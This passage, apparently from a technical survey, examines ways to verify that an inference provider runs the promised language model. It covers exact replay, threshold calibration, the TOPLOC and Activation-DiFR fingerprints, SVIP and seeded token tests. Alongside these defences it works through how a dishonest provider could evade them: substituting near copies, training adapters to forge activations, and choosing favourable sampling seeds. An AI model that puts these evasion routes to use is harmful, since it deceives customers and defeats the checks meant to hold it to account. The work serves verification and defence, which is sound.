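Cankaya instead leaves the provider's kernels unchanged. If a run has no atomic additions, the set-up fully determines its rounding errors, so a verifier who knows the set-up can reproduce them. He changed one condition at a time and checked whether the numbers stayed the same, using NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers (another widely used program for running models).

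| Difference between the two runs | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same model | None |
| H100 or H200 | None |
| A100 or H100, L40S or A40 | They differ |
| Version 12.8 or 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, on an A100 | None |
| Version 11.8 or 12.1 of CUDA | Activations differ by 1–5% |
| Pipeline parallelism over one, two or four GPUs | None |
| Another implementation of attention | They differ |
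| Another batch size | They usually differ, but not in prefills of more than about 4,000 tokens |
| Other text in the neighbouring requests | None |

The prover and verifier have to agree on the GPU model, the exact quantized weights, how the work is split across GPUs, and the versions of all the numerical software, including any custom kernels. These rarely change while a server is running. The prover also has to record the batch size of every forward pass, which takes one whole number per generated token. If the server mixes prefill and decoding in the same pass, the prover must also record each request's phase and length.

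The verifier may not need the same GPU as the prover. Badash and colleagues worked out the rounding behaviour of NVIDIA's tensor cores and reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya extended this kind of emulation to the other operations in a model. His emulator matched all 71 million intermediate numbers from an A100 for one attention block of Qwen3-4B on a 4,000-token input. It also matched a complete forward pass on short inputs. It failed in one case, a 100-token input on an H100, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel whose order of addition he hadn't worked out. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other companies.

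Exact replay also takes more computation than an approximate check. Prefill and decoding add numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding, so the verifier has to repeat the decoding steps with the original batch sizes instead of using the faster prefill. Vosti avoids this for the models it supports, because its prefill and decoding give the same results.

Exact replay detects changes that an approximate comparison misses. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 and compared various discrepancies with the noise from changing the GPU alone. During prefill, a different implementation of attention produced a discrepancy 10.5 times as large as that noise, which is easy to detect. Changing the batch size produced a discrepancy only 1.08 times as large. A provider who secretly added requests to a batch would pass the approximate check but fail the exact one.

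### Tolerating the noise

Karvonen and colleagues expect approximate checks to remain necessary because real providers use several types of GPU and their own kernels. The verifier runs the prover's tokens through its own copy of the model instead of generating an answer, so both sides compute each token from the same preceding text. If they would choose different tokens at one position, that counts as one small discrepancy and doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens.

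With a shared seed, the verifier can measure the size of each discrepancy as a margin, which is the total (logit plus noise) of the token it would have picked minus the total of the token the prover submitted. Suppose the verifier computes totals of 2.3, 2.6 and −0.2 for three candidates. The margin is 0 if the prover submitted the second token. It is 0.3 for the first, which a small rounding error could explain, and 2.8 for the third, which is much harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large margins so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the average. With an activation fingerprint, the verifier instead measures the distance between its own activations and the prover's.

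The designer sets the threshold from the scores of honest runs on trusted machines, averaged over batches with as many tokens as those the protocol will use. With 10,000 honest batches and a target false-rejection rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100 highest scores. With a target of 0.1%, it depends on only the ten highest, so the designer needs more data to set it as reliably. Some designers set the threshold at the highest honest score observed. After n calibration runs, a new honest run has about a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding that threshold, or about 0.25% for 400 runs.

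The calibration runs all pass that test by construction, so they can't be used to estimate the false-rejection rate. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about verifying training, is unusually careful about this. It labels error rates from the calibration runs as only checks on the calibration. Its only real estimate of the false-rejection rate comes from one run with a fresh seed, planned in advance and carried out after the settings were frozen.

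Karvonen and colleagues held back half of their data for testing, but they split it by token. Tokens from the same response could therefore be in both halves, and an unusually noisy response would then have influenced both the threshold and the test. Holding back whole responses, and preferably whole machines, would better show how a new honest provider will fare.

A mistake in the calibration can also look like noise. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, identical set-ups received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different outputs on GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. A designer who included those runs when setting the threshold would have made it loose enough to accept a changed prompt. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date for their reported experiments.

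### Which runs count as honest

Calibration requires someone to decide how much variation is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues always ran the verifier on a reference set-up, a single H200 running vLLM in bf16. They collected honest runs from four other set-ups: four H200s with tensor parallelism, one A100, four A100s with tensor parallelism, and one H200 running HuggingFace's software. Each set-up generated answers of up to 512 tokens to the same 2,000 chat prompts.

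For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the honest set-ups gave nearly the same scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores were much noisier. The table compares its honest runs with three dishonest ones: a compressed cache, 4-bit weights and a temperature of 1.1. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model needn't recompute them, and compressing it to fp8 saves memory. The last column omits tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter excluded.

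| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that match the verifier's | Average margin | Margin exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| One A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| HuggingFace, one H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 |
| Compressed cache, one H200 | 96% | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights, one H200 | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 |
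| Temperature 1.1, one H200 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The HuggingFace run used the right weights, precision and sampling settings, yet it deviated more from the reference than the compressed cache did. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the cause was the mixture-of-experts design or some detail of the software. They decided that a deviation as large as the one from a compressed cache shouldn't count as noise, and left the HuggingFace run out of their main pool. They say the user should ultimately decide whether such differences are acceptable.

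The rule is hard to apply consistently. The run on one A100 stayed in the pool, even though its average margin matched the compressed cache's to two decimal places and its largest margins were more than twice as big. Keeping the run makes practical sense, since A100s are common and a protocol that rejects them would be of little use to many providers. But that is a decision about which providers the protocol should serve, and it can't be made from the scores alone.

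Each addition to the pool reduced soundness. When only the reference set-up counted as honest, the verifier detected all three dishonest runs within a few thousand tokens. With all the vLLM runs in the pool, it could no longer reliably detect the change in temperature, and it needed up to 10,000 tokens to detect the compressed cache almost perfectly. Adding the HuggingFace run made the compressed cache hard to detect too. The verifier could still detect 4-bit weights in every case.

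The temperature result shows how a cheater can benefit from the noise in honest providers' hardware. On an H200, which matched the verifier's hardware, the dishonest run produced smaller margins than an honest run on an A100. A threshold loose enough to pass the A100 run would therefore also pass the dishonest one. The designer could set a separate threshold for each type of hardware, but providers would then have a reason to claim the noisiest type, and the verifier would need a way to check the claim. Another statistic can sometimes help. In this case, the wrong temperature was still detectable from the average log-probability of the submitted tokens, though not from the average margin.

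Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to calibrate. The designer takes one reference set-up, deliberately makes a small change such as compressing the cache, and tolerates any deviation up to the deviation this change causes. The designer then doesn't have to test every honest set-up, and the tolerance is explicit. But any provider may then compress its cache without being caught, so the designer should choose a change that customers wouldn't mind.

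### How false rejections add up

When a response has many fingerprints, a low error rate per fingerprint can lead to a high error rate for the whole response. Ong and colleagues take a fingerprint every 32 tokens, so a 2,000-token response has about 63. Suppose each honest fingerprint fails with probability 0.1%, failures are independent, and one failure is enough to reject the response. An honest response then passes with probability 0.999⁶³, or about 93.9%, so the verifier rejects about 6% of honest responses.

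Real failures probably cluster, because an unstable passage can affect several fingerprints in a row. If all 63 fingerprints always failed together, the verifier would reject only 0.1% of responses. The rejection rate can't exceed 63 × 0.1% = 6.3%, whatever the pattern of failures.

The designer could allow one failed fingerprint per response. If failures are independent, the false-rejection rate would drop from 6% to about 0.19%. But a dishonest provider could then replace 32 tokens in every response and still pass, which is enough to change the answer to a question. If the designer kept the rule that a single failure rejects a response, rejecting at most 0.1% of honest responses would require a failure rate of about 0.0016% per fingerprint.

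Showing with 95% confidence that an honest prover's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. This follows from the 3/n upper bound on the true failure rate p, which comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials, equal to 5%.

The length of the test responses also matters, because longer responses have more fingerprints that can fail. Ong and colleagues tested 400 prompts with 512 generated tokens each, which gives 17 fingerprints per response, including one for the prompt. A 2,000-token response has about 3.7 times as many. If none of the 400 short responses fails, the upper bound on the failure rate per response is 0.75%. For the long response, the bound is about 2.7% if its fingerprints fail independently and at the same rate. That figure may be too low, because Ong and colleagues found that numerical errors grow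 moderately as a response gets longer.

Loosening the threshold reduces false rejections but weakens soundness. If Ong and colleagues had raised their limit from 38 mismatches to 67, honest providers would have had a larger margin, but one of the responses with a hidden instruction would have passed.

### Prompts chosen to make honest provers fail

All of these estimates assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in the test, and that assumption fails if customers deliberately search for unstable prompts. When a computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the leading digits cancel and what remains may be mostly rounding error. Ong and colleagues suggest that a prompt that causes many such cancellations early in the computation could produce errors that build up over a long response. They didn't try to find such prompts, so their results don't show how hard the search would be.

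If one prompt in a million makes an honest provider fail, the average false-rejection rate is very low, but an attacker can submit that prompt repeatedly. To prevent customers from triggering failures on purpose, a designer could let the verifier choose the audit prompts, provided that they look like normal traffic. Customers couldn't use these audits to contest an individual answer, however.

In connection with fp8, Ong and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could predict from its own computation how unstable a response will be, and set a looser threshold for more unstable responses. But a dishonest provider who can recognize prompts that lead to unstable responses would know where cheating is safest.

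A prompt that magnifies rounding errors won't make an honest provider fail an exact replay, because the verifier repeats the same operations in the same order and gets the same errors. A protocol could therefore use an approximate check for routine audits and replay a response exactly before it penalizes anyone. The provider would have to record its batch sizes and software versions from the start, since it can't reconstruct them after a customer complains.

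## Detecting a different model from its activations

To catch a substituted model, a verifier needs numbers that barely change between honest runs but change a lot between models. The largest activations in the last layer have this property, and Ong and colleagues based TOPLOC on them.

Computers store a number such as 11.2 as 1.4 × 2³, where the exponent is 3 and the mantissa holds the digits of 1.4. Ong and colleagues checked how often the exponents of activations agreed with a recomputation, using one late token from each of 2,000 Llama 3.1 8B responses. The exponents matched for 91.5% of all 4,096 activations and 99.5% of the 128 largest. Exponents of small activations match less often because many small activations are what remains after larger numbers cancel.

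### How TOPLOC makes and checks a fingerprint

In TOPLOC, the provider records the values and positions of the 128 last-layer activations with the largest magnitude, once for the prompt and once for every 32 tokens it generates. A value takes two bytes and a position four, so a plain list would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC uses a polynomial to pack the list into 258 bytes.

Just as two points determine a line and three determine a parabola, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. If each point pairs a position with a value, the provider can send just the coefficients, and the verifier can recover a value by evaluating the polynomial at its position. The provider treats the values as whole numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number, so the polynomial itself causes no rounding errors.

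Each position must also fit into two bytes, and some are too large. A 100-token prompt, for example, has 409,600 last-layer activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The provider therefore replaces each position with its remainder after division by an "injective modulus", a number chosen so that no two of the 128 positions have the same remainder.

Suppose a block of text has 30 activations, each with a two-digit code. The first digit is the exponent and the second is one digit of the mantissa, so 52 stands for 1.2 × 2⁵, or 38.4. The three largest activations are at positions 3, 12 and 25, with codes 52, 47 and 45.

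1. The provider tries 11 as the modulus. The remainders are 3, 1 and 3, so two positions collide. With 10, the remainders are 3, 2 and 5, which all differ.
2. The provider finds the parabola through (3, 52), (2, 47) and (5, 45), keeping only remainders after division by 97. The result is P(x) = 78x² + 3x + 20. At x = 2, for instance, the formula gives 338, and dividing 338 by 97 leaves 47.
3. The provider sends the modulus and the coefficients: 10, 78, 3 and 20.
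4. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in one prefill and finds its own three largest activations. Suppose they are at the same positions, with codes 52, 46 and 45. The verifier computes P(3), P(2) and P(5) and gets the provider's codes, 52, 47 and 45. All three exponents match, and the mantissas differ by 0, 1 and 0.

If the activation at position 18 had been slightly larger than the one at position 25 in the verifier's run, the verifier would have computed P(8), which is 89. The provider never recorded position 18, so this result is arbitrary, and its exponent of 8 doesn't match the verifier's 4. Honest runs produce a few mismatches like this because some activations are close to the cut-off, but a different model produces one at almost every position. If the verifier's largest activations were at positions 7, 14 and 21, with exponents 5, 4 and 4, the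 polynomial would give 80, 19 and 4, whose exponents are 8, 1 and 0.

The search for a modulus starts at 65,536 and counts down. Ong and colleagues tested it on 100 million random sets of 128 positions. The first candidate worked for 88% of the sets, and one of the first three worked for 99.8%.

The verifier then counts the exponents that don't match. Where they do match, it measures how many bf16 steps apart the mantissas are. It rejects the fingerprint if any of the following is true:

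- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- The mean mantissa difference is more than 10 steps.
- The median mantissa difference is more than 8 steps.

The polynomial only compresses the data, and all the evidence about the model comes from the activations. For 32 tokens, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 131,072 activations, or 262 KB. Keeping only the largest 128 reduces this by a factor of about 340, and the polynomial reduces it by another factor of three. A verifier that received those 128 activations as a plain list would reach practically the same verdict. The polynomial also contains no secret, so a provider who somehow knew the right values could make a valid fingerprint without running the model.

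### Honest runs and unrelated models

The table gives the worst cases that Ong and colleagues found, which are the noisiest honest fingerprints and the closest dishonest ones.

| Provider's run compared with the verifier's | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, on various pairings of an A100 and one or two RTX 4090s | At most 20 |
| Same model, with various pairings of three attention kernels | At most 28 |
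| Different model | At least 125 |

The 28 mismatches occurred even when both sides used the same attention kernel, so matching the software doesn't remove the noise. The provider still generates token by token while the verifier uses prefill.

The last row covers tests with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B and INTELLECT-1, which shares much of Llama's design. Text from Gemma failed before any comparison because its larger vocabulary includes tokens that the other models lack. A score of 125 is about what random numbers would give. A bf16 exponent has 8 bits, so an arbitrary one has about a 1 in 256 chance of matching, which gives an average of about half a match among 128. Activations at the same position in two models trained separately from scratch have no particular relationship to each other.

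Any limit from 28 to 124 would have separated these runs perfectly, so it hardly matters here that Ong and colleagues chose 38 after seeing the results. Choosing the limit this way would matter much more if a substitute model's scores were close to those of honest runs.

### Why the precision test is one-sided

Ong and colleagues also ran the provider and the verifier at different precisions. In this table, mantissa differences are measured in steps of the verifier's format. A verifier using fp32 has separate limits of 8 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference of 256 steps and a median of 128.

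| Provider | Verifier | Exponent mismatches | Mean mantissa difference | Median mantissa difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | At most 1 | At most 180 | At most 48 | Accept |
| fp32 | bf16 | At most 14 | At most 4.4 | At most 2 | Accept |
| bf16 | bf16 | At most 16 | At most 6.3 | At most 3 | Accept |
| bf16 | fp32 | As few as 0 | At least 27,892 | At least 21,683 | Reject |

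An fp32 provider passes a bf16 verifier, but a bf16 provider fails an fp32 verifier, because bf16 has larger steps. The fp32 mantissa has 16 more bits, so one bf16 step equals 65,536 fp32 steps. The smallest mean difference in the last row, 27,892 fp32 steps, is less than half a bf16 step. Rounding accounts for much of that difference. Rounding a number to the nearest bf16 value moves it by a quarter of a bf16 step on average, or 16,384 fp32 steps, which is already 64 times the fp32 limit.

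A bf16 verifier can't distinguish an fp32 provider from a bf16 one, because the verifier's own results vary by several bf16 steps and the fp32 provider's more accurate numbers are well within that range. Failing to detect the fp32 provider doesn't harm the customer, who gets more precision than the specification requires.

Running the verifier in fp32 wouldn't help it catch a provider who promised bf16 and used fp8. An honest bf16 provider would fail the strict fp32 limits, so the designer would have to loosen them to allow for bf16's noise. The honest provider's precision determines how small a change the verifier can detect.

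### Near copies

An fp8 copy starts from the same weights as the original, so its largest activations have mostly the same positions and roughly the same values. The verifier therefore sees slightly more than the usual noise, rather than 125 mismatches. This is why Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between fp8 and bf16 in their preliminary tests.

Light fine-tuning is even harder to detect, because the provider can make the change as small as it likes. After one small training step, a model's activations may differ from the original's by less than the original's differ between two GPUs. In that case, any threshold that accepts the original model on both GPUs will also accept the fine-tuned model.

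Detecting a different model matters most where volunteers' machines generate text to train a model whose weights keep changing. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a fingerprint called grail Proof for this setting. It uses the 32 largest activations of every token, takes 4 bytes per token, and adapts its tolerance to differences between machines. The paper says that the check stops contributors from using outdated versions of the model. This is hard to do for recent versions, since a version from one step earlier may be a very close copy. The paper's figure of about 148 bits of security can't apply to a copy that falls within the tolerance.

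*TensorCommitments*, which proposes a competing method, reports that in its own tests on Llama 2 13B, TOPLOC caught 82.6% of the attacks. The paper attributes the missed attacks to fixed thresholds and to changes that hardly affect the final activations.

Karvonen and colleagues likewise find that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds fails on small deviations such as quantization. The thresholds have to accept honest runs of every model, so they're looser than most models need. Fitting the decision rule to each model instead allowed the same kind of fingerprint to detect even a compressed cache. The largest activations therefore contain evidence of small changes that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss.

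### Random projections

TOPLOC discards everything except the largest activations. Karvonen and colleagues propose a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR that uses all of them. The provider and verifier generate the same random matrix from a shared seed, and each multiplies its activations by the matrix. This turns the 4,096 activations of a token into a short list of perhaps 8 numbers. The verifier then measures the distance between the provider's list and its own:

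f = Pa,  f̂ = Pâ,  d = ‖f − f̂‖

Here a and â are the provider's and verifier's activations, and P is the random matrix, whose rows are perpendicular to one another. The seed for P is unrelated to the one for sampling tokens, so the method also works when the provider won't disclose how it samples.

Suppose a token has only four activations, which are 3, −1, 2 and 4 in the provider's run. The matrix has two rows, ½(1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, 1). The first gives (3 − 1 − 2 + 4)/2 = 2 and the second gives (3 + 1 + 2 + 4)/2 = 5, so the fingerprint is (2, 5). An honest verifier might compute 3.2 for the first activation and agree on the rest. Its fingerprint would be (2.1, 5.1), which is 0.14 from the provider's. A verifier running a different model might get activations of 4, 1, 0 and 4, which give a fingerprint of (4.5, 3.5), at a distance of 2.9 from the provider's.

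The distances between the original lists were 0.2 and 3, so in the short lists the small difference stayed small and the large one stayed large. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances, up to a known scale factor, if the short list has enough numbers. A slight change spread over thousands of activations, such as the one quantization causes, therefore still affects the fingerprint.

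Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a random dishonest batch of tokens scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also calculate a stricter AUC that uses only thresholds with a false-rejection rate below 1%.

The abstract reports an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights from two tokens, but this is the ordinary AUC. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models, the strict AUC is 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. Compressing the cache changes the activations less, and the strict AUC is 0.70 with four tokens, 0.93 with eight and 0.998 with sixteen. For a wrong sampling seed, the strict AUC stays at about 0.51 however many tokens the verifier uses, because the seed affects which token the software picks but not the activations that the model computes from a given text.

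The next table compares how much data the two fingerprints need to detect a compressed cache from 32 tokens. Each cell gives the bytes per token for Activation-DiFR, then for TOPLOC with a fitted decision rule.

| Strict AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.31 | 1.4 / 7.3 |
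| 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 2.0 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.31 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 7.3 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR needs about half as much data as TOPLOC when the provider and verifier use the same type of GPU, and between a seventh and a little over half as much when they use different types. Matching the verifier's GPU to the provider's, where possible, saves more data than switching methods. For a strict AUC of 0.9999 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needs 80 times as much data when the provider moves from an H200 to an A100.

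Neither fingerprint adds much work for the provider. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-weight model with the help of machines that anyone could contribute. Adding TOPLOC fingerprints to the text these machines generated slowed them by only about 1%. A separate processor built the fingerprints while the GPU continued with the next tokens.

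### A check that doesn't need the model

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR both require the verifier to run the full model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a check that involves a third party, the platform that connects customers with providers. The platform trains a set of small neural networks for each large model and gives the customer a secret, which the provider receives only in encoded form.

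The provider runs the prompt through the large model and feeds the last-layer activations and the encoded secret into one of the small networks. It sends the customer the result, which is about 4 KB. The customer computes one answer from this result and another from the prompt and the secret, and accepts if the two are close. The check takes the customer less than 0.01 seconds and about 1.4 GB of memory.

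With five large models and six substitutes of up to 7 billion weights, the false-rejection rate was 3.0–4.4% per prompt and the false-acceptance rate was at most 2.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest combining many prompts to reduce both. For 30 prompts to Llama 3.1 70B, with half of them needed to pass, they calculate a false-rejection rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. They use a normal approximation, which is very inaccurate this far from the mean. The exact binomial formula gives about 10⁻¹⁶. Both calculations assume that failures are independent.

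If there were no secret, a provider could search directly for a vector that passes, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. To attack the protocol with the secret in use, Sun and colleagues trained an adapter, a small network that converts a smaller model's activations into an imitation of the large model's. After seeing several hundred prompts under one secret, the adapter passed more than half the time. The platform therefore has to replace each secret after 400–600 prompts, and it should retrain the whole system after about 80–120 million prompts.

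The customer has to trust the platform with all of this, and according to the paper, the method offers no strict security guarantee. It also examines only the prompt, so a provider could run the prompt through the large model, send a genuine result and then write the whole answer with a small model.

### Whether cheating still saves money

The case for activation fingerprints is partly economic. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider can't make a valid fingerprint without running the correct model, which means "incurring the same computational and memory costs they sought to avoid". If so, substituting a different model would save the provider nothing.

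By the paper's own figures, prefilling an existing answer costs only 20–33% as much as generating it, so a provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the promised model's prefill on it.

The table gives estimates of the provider's cost per answer in such cases, as percentages of the cost of honest generation by a 70B model. The estimates are based on the assumptions that cost is proportional to the number of weights and that an fp8 copy is 1.5 times as fast as the original, the speed-up that NVIDIA reports. They exclude the cost of processing the prompt.

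| Model that writes the answer | Without a fingerprint | With a genuine fingerprint from the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Promised 70B model at 16 bits | 100% | About 100% |
| 8B model | About 11% | 31–45% |
| fp8 copy of the 70B model | About 67% | 87–100% |

The economic argument works well for the fp8 copy, where the extra prefill uses up most or all of the saving, but it fails for the 8B model, where the provider still saves more than half. It is strongest for near copies, which are also the hardest substitutes to detect from their activations. A long prompt with a short answer reduces the incentive further, because the provider has to run the prompt through the large model anyway.

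Speculative decoding may also reduce an honest provider's costs. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in parallel and replaces those it rejects. This leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, and Karvonen and colleagues say it is often two to three times as fast as ordinary generation. If cost fell by the same factor, honest answers would cost 33–50% in the table's terms, and the provider who uses an 8B model would gain little. But busy servers already read the weights once for many requests, so they may save less.

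The provider should have to send a fingerprint with every answer. If the verifier asks for fingerprints only after it has chosen which answers to check, a cheater can run the large model only for those few. In the system that Jaghouar and colleagues describe, contributors send a fingerprint with every answer and don't know in advance which answers the verifier will check.

The economic argument also assumes that nobody can imitate the activations with much less compute. Ong and colleagues argue that a small model that could reliably mimic the large one's last layer would be about as good as the large one, which seems unlikely unless the large model is poorly trained. This reasoning holds for the complete last layer, because those activations determine the probabilities of the next token. But a TOPLOC fingerprint covers only 128 of 131,072 activations, and a cheater can get 38 of the 128 exponents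 wrong, so an imitation could pass even if it is much worse than the large model.

Such an imitation may be difficult. The adapter that defeated SVIP had to pass a trained network's comparison, while one aimed at TOPLOC would have to find the right positions and at least 90 correct exponents. Ong and colleagues leave these attacks to future work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* treats forged activations as a practical threat, because a provider who substitutes a cheaper model knows the promised model's weights and can use them to construct a false record. Resistance to such forgery is strong other-model soundness, and tests with genuine records can't establish it.

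### Reproducing the activations and writing the text

Even an unforgeable fingerprint would show only that the specified model produces these activations when it processes the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could write an answer by hand and still send a genuine fingerprint for it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe an activation fingerprint as a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity", and Ong and colleagues say that proving the model generated the text requires inspecting how the provider sampled the tokens.

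Jaghouar and colleagues faced this gap in practice, so their verifier also checks the probability that the large model gives to each submitted token. When the large model wrote the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. When a smaller model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0, of tokens that the large model would rarely have chosen. The verifier also rejects an answer that stops where the model gave the end-of-text token a probability of 0.1 or less, because contributors could otherwise save computation by cutting answers short.

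This check works best when the two models' predictions often differ. A near copy of the large model, or a small model trained to imitate it, would produce few improbable tokens. A shared seed allows a stricter test of the tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining such a test with Activation-DiFR for the highest confidence.

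## Detecting a different model from the text alone

Text is weaker evidence than activations, because two similar models choose the same token most of the time. But every customer already receives the text, and a verifier who knows the seed can also check how the provider sampled each token. Karvonen and colleagues' seeded test, Token-DiFR, scores each token by its margin, the gap between the token's total and the total of the verifier's own choice.

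### Sampling with known noise

Gumbel-Max sampling computes each noise value as −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. A u of 0.5 gives 0.37 and a u of 0.99 gives 4.6. Sampling this way is equivalent to a race in which each token finishes after a random time, and a token that is twice as likely takes half as long on average. Each token's chance of finishing first equals its probability.

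Suppose the promised model gives "cold", "mild" and "wet" logits of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5, which at temperature 1 are probabilities of 56%, 31% and 13%. A compressed copy gives them logits of 1.8, 1.5 and 0.6, or probabilities of 49%, 36% and 15%. The table shows the results for three sets of noise.

| Noise | Promised model's totals | Copy's totals | Promised model picks | Copy picks | Margin of the copy's token |
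|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 | 2.5, 1.2, 0.6 | 2.3, 1.3, 0.7 | cold | cold | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.5 | 1.9, 2.0, 1.6 | cold | mild | 0.2 |
| −0.4, 1.9, 0.3 | 1.6, 3.3, 0.8 | 1.4, 3.4, 0.9 | mild | mild | 0 |

In the second row, "mild" looks normal because the promised model picks it 31% of the time, and only the noise shows that it was the wrong choice here.

If every token had these logits, the copy would disagree with the promised model on about 7.5% of tokens. With no rounding noise, a verifier who knew the seed would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement within 39 tokens. Without the seed, the verifier would have to detect that "cold" came up 49% of the time instead of 56%. That would take about 480 tokens, even allowing a 5% rate of false positives and a 5% rate of false negatives.

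The specification has to name the sampling method as well as the seed. HuggingFace's software draws a single random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the possible words according to their probabilities. In the example, a number up to 0.56 gives "cold" and one from there to 0.87 gives "mild". The same seed would therefore produce different text under the two methods, and an honest provider who used the wrong one would fail verification.

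### Who chooses the seed

With a fixed seed, a provider has a choice only where two or three totals are nearly tied, but a provider that picks the seed has much more freedom. Suppose a customer asks a yes-or-no question and the promised model would answer "no" 10% of the time. A provider that wants a "no" would need about ten attempts on average to find a suitable seed, and each attempt only requires new noise on the same logits.

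A particular long text is practically impossible to justify this way. On Llama 3.1 8B, an average token has a probability of roughly e^(−0.5), so a typical 100-token answer has a probability of about e^(−50). But a provider who uses a near copy doesn't need a particular text. The copy in the example would agree with the promised model on every token of a 20-token answer about 21% of the time. Without running the promised model, the provider could generate several versions with different seeds and send the one in which the copy's chosen tokens won by the widest margins.

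The customer should therefore supply the seed. vLLM accepts one with each request. Sending a seed with every request is safer, because a provider could treat occasional seeded requests as audits and serve only those honestly.

### How much text a seeded test needs

Karvonen and colleagues ran Token-DiFR on the same three models and prompts as Activation-DiFR. They describe the data as roughly a million tokens per configuration, but the counts they list range from about 380,000 to 810,000.

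For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the verifier matched honest providers on 99% of tokens. Because most tokens are easy to predict, even a provider with the wrong seed matched on 76–85% across the three models. A 4-bit copy matched on 92–93%. The verifier has to check a lot of text because only the few tokens that are hard to predict help it detect a different model.

The next table gives the strict AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model, when honest providers may use different hardware.

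| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | Compressed cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is again the ordinary AUC. For the two smaller models, detecting a compressed cache typically took 1,000–5,000 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR needs several hundred times as many tokens as Activation-DiFR. From a batch of 10,000 tokens, or about 20 long answers, the verifier can learn something about the batch as a whole but can't identify which answer was wrong.

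Judging by the raw scores, fp8 weights seem even harder to detect on this model than a compressed cache. The fp8 copy matched the verifier on 97% of tokens, as often as the honest run on an A100, and its average margin was smaller.

An average can also hide a rare fault. In one simulated bug, on 1% of tokens, the software ignored the logits and chose at random between the two most likely candidates. The average margin did not reveal this bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When Karvonen and colleagues set all but the largest 0.01% of scores to zero, they detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such statistics side by side, but each one adds false rejections. Five statistics that each reject 1% of honest batches could together reject up to 5%.

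Speculative decoding is also a problem for completeness. The small model that proposes tokens makes its own random draws, so a verifier who replays ordinary sampling would reject an honest provider. In a fix that Karvonen and colleagues suggest but haven't tested, the provider would record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token at the end, and the verifier would also need the small model.

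### Average likelihood and how to fool it

If the provider won't accept a seed, the verifier can still measure how likely the submitted tokens are by computing their cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the verifier's model assigns to each token. In the example above, −ln(p) is 0.57 for "cold", 1.17 for "mild" and 2.07 for "wet". A substitute model tends to raise the average because it picks tokens to which the promised model assigns lower probability.

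Karvonen and colleagues found that cross-entropy needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect quantization. Cross-entropy is better at detecting a small rise in temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the text.

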